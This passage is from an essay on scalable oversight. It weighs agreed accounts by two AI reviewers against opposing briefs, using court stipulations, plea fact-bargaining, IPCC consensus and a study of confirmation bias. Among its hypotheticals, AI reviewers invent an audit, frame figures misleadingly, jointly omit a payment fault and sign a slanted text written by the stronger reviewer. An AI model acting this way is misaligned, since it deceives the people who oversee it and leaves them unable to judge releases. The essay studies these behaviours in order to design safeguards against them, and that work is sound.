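There is better evidence that agreement can correct mistakes when a question has a definite answer. In *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice* (Wong, Aharoni and colleagues, 2015), 580 scientists estimated the probability that a defendant had used a particular stairwell. The facts they received implied one correct figure, but 88% of unaided answers were wrong, and better-qualified scientists did no better. Twelve experts on a panel exchanged their reasoning anonymously, and after two rounds all of them reached the correct answer. Scientists who learned the panel's conclusion made fewer errors.

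This is encouraging for methods that require experts to give each other reasons. However, the panel members had no clients, and the researchers passed on a consensus they knew to be right. Two hired experts might negotiate a text that is wrong.

### False statements

Under party argument, B can expose A's invented audit, but the manager will already have read about it and must decide whom to believe. If the two reviewers must agree on a text, B can remove the audit before she sees it.

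Margaret Kovera's *Expert Evidence* reports that an opposing expert who criticises flawed research tends to make jurors more sceptical of experts in general, without making them better at recognising poor methods. Jurors seem to conclude that the experts are hired guns, or that scientists disagree about the subject. Cross-examination doesn't seem to make them better at spotting flaws either. Individual jurors in Salerno and colleagues' study did respond to specific criticism, so this doesn't always happen. But if B's truthful rebuttal made the manager sceptical in general, it would also hurt B, because the manager might stop believing in the audit and the untested path too.

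B has to recognise the lie first, although software can catch some lies without B's help, as it did with invented quotations in the AI debates about stories.

Striking out a lie also keeps the manager from learning that A tried to deceive her, which she would want to know before reading A's next report. She should keep a record of every line that one reviewer proposed and the other refused, and the reason for the refusal. She doesn't need to read the record before deciding on the release, but someone should check it later for false claims.

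### True facts in a misleading frame

A true statement can also mislead, depending on how an adviser presents it. Suppose the bank fails to answer 200 of the company's 200,000 payment requests each month. A writes that the change makes no difference to 99.9% of payments. B writes that 200 customers a month could pay twice. Both figures are accurate, but they would leave the manager with different impressions.

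In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) studied how competition affects framing by asking adults and students for their opinions on managing urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Some people saw the issue framed one way, such as a matter of free speech, while others saw competing frames, such as free speech and public safety.

Chong and Druckman found that competition between frames changed their effects but did not eliminate them, and that a frame's quality mattered more than how often people saw it. Strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel out, while a strong frame usually prevailed over a weak one. So if A and B are about equally persuasive, two briefs may protect the manager from framing well enough. She needs more protection if A is much better than B at choosing its words. Chong and Druckman measured opinions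 that could not be right or wrong, so they showed that frames influence people but did not test whether frames lead people into error.

An agreed line can give the manager both numbers: "The bank does not answer about 200 of the company's 200,000 monthly payment requests." The reviewers then don't have to choose between a reassuring percentage and an alarming count. They still have to choose their words, though, and "resends the request" sounds safer than "asks for the money again". If they cannot agree on neutral wording, they could print both versions or add a disclaimer like the one the IRS uses for "partnership".

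### The agreed account as an anchor

A sceptic could reply that the agreed account is itself an unusually powerful frame. The manager reads it first, both reviewers have signed it, and it may shape how she interprets everything she reads afterwards.

Liu and colleagues' experiment seems to support this worry. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, but 41% when that debater spoke second. The first speaker therefore won about 60% of the time, whether right or wrong.

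Liu and colleagues interpret this gap as an effect of speaking order, but it could just mean that two of the four mysteries were easier. The debater with the right answer spoke first in every version of two mysteries and second in every version of the other two. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to rerun each debate with the speaking order reversed.

If the order effect is real, it is also a problem for party argument, where one adviser has to speak first. An agreed account removes the advantage of speaking first, because the manager forms her first impression from facts that both sides accept. That impression will harm her only if the facts are wrong, incomplete or slanted towards whoever wrote the draft.

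Even a fair account may also reassure the manager before she reaches the question that matters most, because the account leaves that question out when the reviewers cannot agree on it. The account could avoid this by opening with the dispute: "The reviewers disagree about whether the bank would take a customer's money twice." She would then know why the missing test matters when she reads about it. A company with many past changes could also measure this anchoring effect by giving some managers the account before the briefs and others the account afterwards.

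### When an agreed account helps

Both reviewers must also be competent. If two of Wong and colleagues' scientists had worked independently and without the panel's help, both would have been wrong about 77% of the time (0.88 × 0.88). If they had made the same mistake, neither would have corrected it, however much each wanted to beat the other. Exchanging reasons might have helped them, as it helped the panel, but only if one of them could recognise a better argument.

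The facts have to be checkable. Otzipka and Volbert's review of earlier research suggests that drift is worst when the evidence is ambiguous. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises McAuliff and Arter's study of 100 experts, which found that features of the evidence may affect whether drift occurs. The reference numbers in a log therefore belong in the account, but a judgment such as "the risk is acceptable" does not. If the reviewers tried to agree on that opinion, the result would depend on who bargained harder.

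Finally, both reviewers must be required to include what is true, because opponents who can freely veto each other's statements may leave the manager with no information. This requirement should cover qualifications as well as separate facts, so a reviewer who proposes a statement should have to accept any true statement the other needs to add to put it in context.

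## Where agreed facts hide manipulation

A duty to include every true fact does little good when both reviewers would rather leave out the silent bank, because neither will object to the omission. Courts have dealt with this problem for more than two centuries, and their most useful remedies don't depend on the parties.

### Lawsuits without an opponent

American federal courts may decide only genuine disputes, but two people who want the same ruling can fake one. In *Lord v. Veazie*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1850, Veazie had sold Lord some company shares and promised that they carried certain rights on a river in Maine. Lord sued him for breaking that promise, and they gave the court an agreed statement of facts, though both wanted the same answer about the river. An outsider whose own rights depended on that answer told the Supreme Court that the dispute was staged. The Court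 dismissed the case and called such suits contempt of court.

The lawsuit in *United States v. Johnson* (1943) was staged more elaborately. A tenant sued his landlord for charging more than wartime rent controls allowed, and the trial judge ruled that the controls were unconstitutional. The tenant later swore that he had sued under a false name at the landlord's request. He said he had never met his lawyer or read the complaint, and had learned from a local newspaper how much money he was demanding. The federal government, which had joined the case to defend the law, told the court about this, and the Supreme Court set the ruling aside.

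Both deceptions failed because someone who stood to lose from them could object. In *Hylton v. United States* (1796), nobody objected. Daniel Hylton and the government wanted to find out whether a federal tax on carriages was constitutional, but the sum at stake was too small for an appeal to the Supreme Court. They therefore agreed, falsely, that Hylton kept 125 carriages for his own private use, which brought the claim to $2,000 at $16 each for tax and penalty. They also agreed that he would owe only $16 if he lost. The Court accepted these facts and upheld the tax. The false count probably did little harm, because Congress's power to tax a carriage doesn't depend on how many carriages a man owns.

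*Buck v. Bell* (1927) shows what can happen when the false facts matter. A Virginia law let state institutions sterilise people whom officials considered mentally deficient by heredity, and one institution chose a young woman, Carrie Buck, as a test case. Her lawyer had served on the institution's board and supported sterilisation. He called no witnesses and didn't contest the claim that Buck, her mother and her baby daughter were all "feeble-minded". Buck's school record had been normal, and her daughter later made the honour roll. The Supreme Court upheld the law eight to one, and the institution sterilised Buck. The legal historian Paul Lombardo later documented how closely her lawyer had worked with the other side.

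Buck's case went to trial with two lawyers, witnesses and cross-examination, and nobody signed an agreed account. It looked like party argument, and the judges had no obvious reason to doubt that it was. Party argument therefore offers little protection when the advisers share a goal.

The AI counterpart would be two copies of one model, both biased toward releasing the software, perhaps because their training rewarded releases. Without coordinating, both could leave out the silent bank as unimportant. If the manager asked them for opposing briefs, they could argue at length about whether five seconds is the right delay before a repeated request. That might mislead her more than a joint statement would, because she would think somebody had tried hard to find a fault.

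She has a better chance if people outside the arrangement can see the account and object to it, as the outsider did in *Lord v. Veazie*. The customer service team, which would have to handle the double payments, has a reason to ask about them even if neither reviewer does.

### Facts that both lawyers leave out

Opponents can also come to share an interest during a case. Most defendants in American criminal courts plead guilty after negotiating with the prosecutor. The prosecutor avoids a trial and the defendant hopes for a shorter sentence, so both may want the judge to know less.

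Sentencing guidelines that took effect in federal courts in 1987 gave lawyers a strong reason to hide certain facts. The guidelines convert details such as the type and weight of a drug into a range of prison terms, and until 2005 judges generally had to stay within that range. Lawyers who thought the range too harsh could agree on a smaller weight. *Negotiated Pleas Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (Nagel and Schulhofer, 1989) identified this "fact bargaining". Their follow-up, *A Tale of Three Cities* (1992), drew on case files from three court districts and interviews with the people who had handled the cases.

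One prosecutor described a young man who had come to buy cocaine. The sentencing range for ordinary cocaine would have been about 63 to 78 months in prison, but some of the drug was crack, which raised it to around 150. The prosecutor thought this unjustified, so he left the crack out of the agreement. Then the probation officer, who investigates each case for the judge, phoned to ask whether some of the cocaine had been crack, and reported it. The prosecutor had to ask the judge openly for a lower sentence, and got the defendant back to the range they had bargained for.

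How often such bargains succeed is hard to measure, because a successful one leaves few traces. *A Tale of Three Cities* gives different estimates for different districts:

- In one district, where the chief prosecutor insisted on following the guidelines, evasion was infrequent.
- In another, 19 of 93 files (20%) showed signs of evasion. In two of the 19, the judge had undone its effect.
- In the third, the files showed evasion in 8% of cases. This was a minimum, because files don't reveal charges that a prosecutor never brought. Probation officers suggested 25%, and senior prosecutors accepted that figure.

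Lynch's *Booker Circumvention?* (2019) reports that the two researchers' later work put the total at 20% to 35% of cases. All these figures include dropped charges and other manoeuvres, so omitted facts account for only part of them. The practice also seems to have continued. A 2019 study by Thea Johnson, cited in Criminal Legal News' *Fictional Pleas and Hidden Departures*, found that pleas based on fictions were common in federal courts.

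King's *Judicial oversight of negotiated sentences in a world of bargained punishment* describes surveys that dealt more directly with agreed facts. More than 25% of judges said that stipulations understated the offence somewhat frequently or very frequently, and another 12% said this happened about half the time. Probation officers in 43% of districts reported that the sentence calculations in plea agreements usually lacked accurate and complete supporting facts. King nevertheless thinks most stipulations reflect reasonable compromise. A probation officer who isn't a lawyer may not see why a piece of evidence is too weak to use.

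Nagel and Schulhofer acknowledged that some of the hidden bargains may have led to fairer sentences, and objected mainly to the secrecy. When a judge openly gives a sentence below the range, the commission that writes the guidelines can see that the range may be too harsh and reconsider it, but it gets no such evidence if lawyers reach the same sentence by leaving out the crack. A and B might likewise omit a fault because they consider it trivial, and they might be right. But the company would then keep a badly designed safety requirement that its reviewers had stopped applying.

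### A judge who can look past the agreement

The U.S. Sentencing Commission anticipated this problem in section 6B1.4 of its guidelines (*Sentencing Procedures, Plea Agreements, and Crime Victims' Rights*, 2025). Under that section, a stipulation must set out the relevant facts of what the defendant actually did and must "not contain misleading facts". The parties must also identify any relevant facts they dispute. According to the official commentary, they should point out areas of uncertainty and need not present "an appearance of agreement" where none exists. If they think the usual sentence would be too harsh, they should disclose the real facts and explain why the judge should be lenient.

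Lawyers who have agreed to mislead the judge will not report each other for breaking these rules, so the section also lets the judge set aside the stipulation and decide the facts herself. She has the help of the probation officer's report, which a defendant cannot waive. The officer normally sends the report to both sides at least 35 days before sentencing. Each side then has 14 days to object, and the judge receives any unresolved objections with the officer's comments on them.

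Defendants have challenged this arrangement without success. In *United States v. Mason*, both sides knew that they had stipulated to the wrong amount of cocaine. The appeal court held that the trial judge could reject their figure and use the true one from the report. In the Fifth Circuit's *United States of America v. Jesus Garcia* (1990), the defendant argued that a judge who has accepted a stipulation must keep to it, and lost. A tax judge has much less freedom, as the *Verkouteren* hotel case showed.

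Independent investigation changes what the parties can hope to gain. Nagel and Schulhofer found that defence lawyers were more hostile to probation officers than to prosecutors, because they believed prosecutors would concede more if the officers weren't watching. The defence's real contest was now with the probation officer instead of the prosecutor, so the officer in effect gave the judge the opposing side that would otherwise have been missing.

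But an investigator who relies on the parties adds very little. One judge in the district with the 93 files forbade probation officers to investigate independently or use facts outside the plea agreement. In his cases, their reports repeated the stipulations word for word. Nagel and Schulhofer left 18 of his files out of their estimate because they couldn't tell what the parties had omitted.

King describes several ways the check can fail even without such an order. Prosecutors can skip over information when they brief the officer, and defence lawyers can advise clients not to discuss the crime. Some officers don't have time to contact witnesses and use the prosecution's description instead. Others reportedly stop investigating once they hear that there is a stipulation. Judges often accept the plea agreement before reading the report.

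Suppose that A and B leave a serious fault out of 20 of every 100 accounts, and that an independent engineer finds 80% of such faults when she investigates properly. She would miss four. If she investigates only half the accounts because she trusts the two signatures on the rest, she would miss 12. The manager should therefore have her examine the change before she sees the account, with her own access to the code and the bank's rules. An AI model could do this more cheaply, though it may miss the same faults as the reviewers.

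Opposing briefs would not have solved the problem in the plea cases. When the prosecutor and the defence lawyer both want the shorter sentence, neither will mention the crack, even in separate briefs.

### When one side writes for both

An agreed account can also mislead when the sides are real opponents but one of them is too weak to protect itself. George Lovenguth, a Marine veteran of the Vietnam War, had severe post-traumatic stress disorder and had spent long periods homeless or in hospital. In the early 1990s, the IRS claimed he owed just over $1,000 in tax for one year and about $4,000 for the next. Many of its letters went to his former wife's house. By the time one reached him in 2000, the debt had grown to almost $18,000, most of it interest. He paid, then asked the US Tax Court to cancel the interest.

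In *Lovenguth v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, Judge Holmes (2007) describes how Lovenguth, who had no lawyer, came to sign the stipulation. The IRS's lawyer wrote it himself, guessing what Lovenguth would say at trial, and telephoned more than a dozen times in two weeks to remind him of the deadline. Lovenguth thought the lawyer was there to help him. Two days before the deadline, the lawyer threatened to "eat [him] up in court". Lovenguth was frightened of missing another deadline, and he signed.

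The stipulation looked balanced because it included his side of the story, but it recorded only what he would say, not that any of it was true. It likewise presented his documents only as proof that somebody had written certain words. The parties had asked the court to decide the case from the stipulation alone, without a trial, so he would have had no chance to prove anything. Holmes concluded that the stipulation prevented him from pointing to any useful evidence.

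Volunteer lawyers then took up his case and asked the court to set the stipulation aside. He had also missed several legal questions, such as whether the time limit for a refund should have stopped running while he was unable to manage his finances. The IRS replied that the stipulation already contained every relevant fact. Holmes answered that letting the opposing party decide what was relevant was not the voluntary exchange the court had in mind.

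Holmes released Lovenguth from the stipulation, mainly because Lovenguth had not understood the process. Holmes also considered that Lovenguth had no lawyer when he signed, that nobody had negotiated the text with him, and that the case had not yet gone to trial. Holmes found no misconduct. The IRS's lawyer was dealing with a confrontational opponent and might reasonably have thought that writing the stipulation was kinder than asking the court to dismiss the case.

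This safeguard protects weak parties more than it protects the truth. In May 2006, the IRS asked the same court to release it from two paragraphs of a 21-page stipulation, saying it had been mistaken about whether a partnership's settlement automatically bound one of the partners. The judge refused in *Mathia v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (Marvel, 2007). The IRS had lawyers and should have checked its own files before signing, while the taxpayers had relied on the agreement and given up their chance to present evidence. The judge wasn't persuaded that the paragraphs were wrong, but she made clear that a party's own mistake would not have been enough to release it.

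A strong AI reviewer (A) paired with a weaker one (B) could produce a document like Lovenguth's without lying. A might draft the line "Reviewer B has expressed concern about repeated requests," and B would sign because the statement is true. The manager would learn that B is worried, but not that the software creates a new reference number each time a request is repeated, which is what makes the concern serious. A good rule is that an account should give B's evidence whenever it reports B's opinion.

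Opposing briefs might not have helped Lovenguth either. Before the volunteers arrived, his written argument was only three sentences long. But it mentioned that another part of the government had been sending him disability payments since 1991 and so knew his addresses, which later became one of his lawyers' main points. Even a weak opponent can put a useful fact in front of the judge. Under a binding stipulation, he may lose that chance without realising it.

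A capable adviser on his own side rescued him. The manager could give B a similar adviser by asking another model to read B's private notes, compare them with the account and list anything missing. She should also let B reopen the account until she has made her decision. The Tax Court must be fair to an opponent who relied on a signature, but A suffers no injustice if B remembers a fact late.

### What a consensus leaves out

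Honest and equally capable experts can also mislead a judge if they report only what they can agree on. Every few years, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarises climate research for governments, which approve the summary line by line. In 2007 it projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Scientists had recently seen some glaciers speed up, but their models could not yet reproduce this, and they had no agreed way to estimate how much faster the ice might flow.

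The IPCC's summary stated this exclusion beside the figures. It added that faster ice flow could raise the upper end by 10 to 20 centimetres if the flow increased in step with temperature, and that larger values were also possible. But a planner deciding how high to build a sea wall needs a number, and 59 centimetres was the one that stood out.

Later that year, the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues criticised the report in *Science*. They argued that seeking consensus tends to push aside the processes that scientists understand least, and that policymakers then anchor on the agreed figures. They wanted future reports to give more space to disagreements and to unlikely but extreme outcomes, and to use evidence from outside the main models, such as ancient sea levels and surveys of expert judgment.

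Everyone involved in the sea-level estimate knew about the ice, unlike the members of a group with a hidden profile. They couldn't agree on a figure for it, so they left it out of the range, which had the same effect on a hasty reader as setting the figure to zero.

The IPCC changed its approach in its 2021 report. It gave a likely sea level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 if emissions were very high, and said separately that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out because of uncertainty about the ice sheets. It labelled that possibility "low confidence". A planner could see both what most scientists expected and how bad things might be, without mistaking the extreme case for a forecast.

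For the payment software, A and B might agree that the change will cost "between $200 and $900 a month in refunds, excluding any double payments". This would be accurate, but the manager would probably remember $900, even though double payments are her main worry. She should ask the reviewers to list whatever they excluded, with each reviewer's estimate of how much each item could matter. If A says $0 for double payments and B says $40,000, she knows to look into them, even though she can't tell who is right.

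Party argument would probably have done better here. An advocate for higher sea walls would have started with the ice sheets, and Oppenheimer and his colleagues did correct the impression by arguing in public. But an opposing advocate would have stressed how little anyone knew about the ice, and a layperson could have concluded that scientists agreed on nothing. The 2021 format mostly avoids this problem.

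### Checking that makes a judge too confident

Judges can protect themselves from all these omissions by checking, but people often check in a way that only reassures them. In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and six co-authors tested this by giving 106 freelance workers 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first gave an estimate of which of two possible answers was right. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasons, knowing that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a second estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a third.

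The research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when the answer was wrong. This happened even among the later participants, who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But participants were right about 74% of the time, and always believing the AI would have made them right 75% of the time.

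Recchia and his co-authors suspect that participants found support for some of the AI's claims and took it as support for the conclusion. In one question, the AI broke a Lojban sentence into parts and explained each one. Someone who looks up three parts and finds them correct will feel more confident in the answer, even if the mistake is in the fourth.

An agreed account invites the same error, because its lines are chosen to be easy to confirm. Suppose the manager is 75% sure that the change is safe, and asks an engineer to confirm the account's claim that all 412 tests pass. If all the tests would pass for 95% of safe changes and 90% of unsafe ones, the confirmation should raise her confidence only to 76%. She may feel much surer than that, because she has checked something and it was true. She would have learned far more by asking what happens when the bank doesn't answer.

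The experiment had one AI adviser and no signed account, so it doesn't measure how people respond to an agreement. Two signatures might make people even more trusting, since Jiang and colleagues' AI judge readily adopted an agreed answer and real judges often follow a neutral expert. The experiment also used GPT-4, which is an old model. A newer one would make fewer mistakes on such questions, but its mistakes would probably be harder for a layperson to find.

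Good results can also hide a lack of checking. Bowman and colleagues found in 2022 that people working with a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. When Recchia's team reanalysed the data, people did worse on general-knowledge questions if they exchanged more than one message with the model. The successful participants may have used their own answer when they already knew it and otherwise believed the model. That strategy helps only while people know things the model doesn't, so it doesn't help the manager, who knows less than her reviewers about every line of the code.

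Another of the team's experiments offers some support for party argument. 192 people each discussed four questions with a chatbot, and half first read an argument for each answer. Those who had read both arguments moved less towards the chatbot's answer, and they were right more often when it was wrong. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it needs repeating. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, a difference that could be chance, and people who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities. Since the chatbot was right three times out of four, some of their extra doubt was misplaced. The published version of *Confirmation bias* cautions that such results apply only to the simple procedures tested.

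The manager could ask one reviewer to write the strongest honest case against release, then read it alongside the account. This would help most when the account is wrong, but it would also somewhat weaken her justified confidence in good changes.

She could also get an opinion from somebody who has not seen the account. Recchia and his co-authors gave the 48 questions to ten more people, who researched them without first reading an AI answer. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that reading the AI's answer first moved both strong and weak researchers towards the AI's level of accuracy. An engineer who has already shown that she can find planted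 faults should therefore write down her verdict before she sees the signed account.
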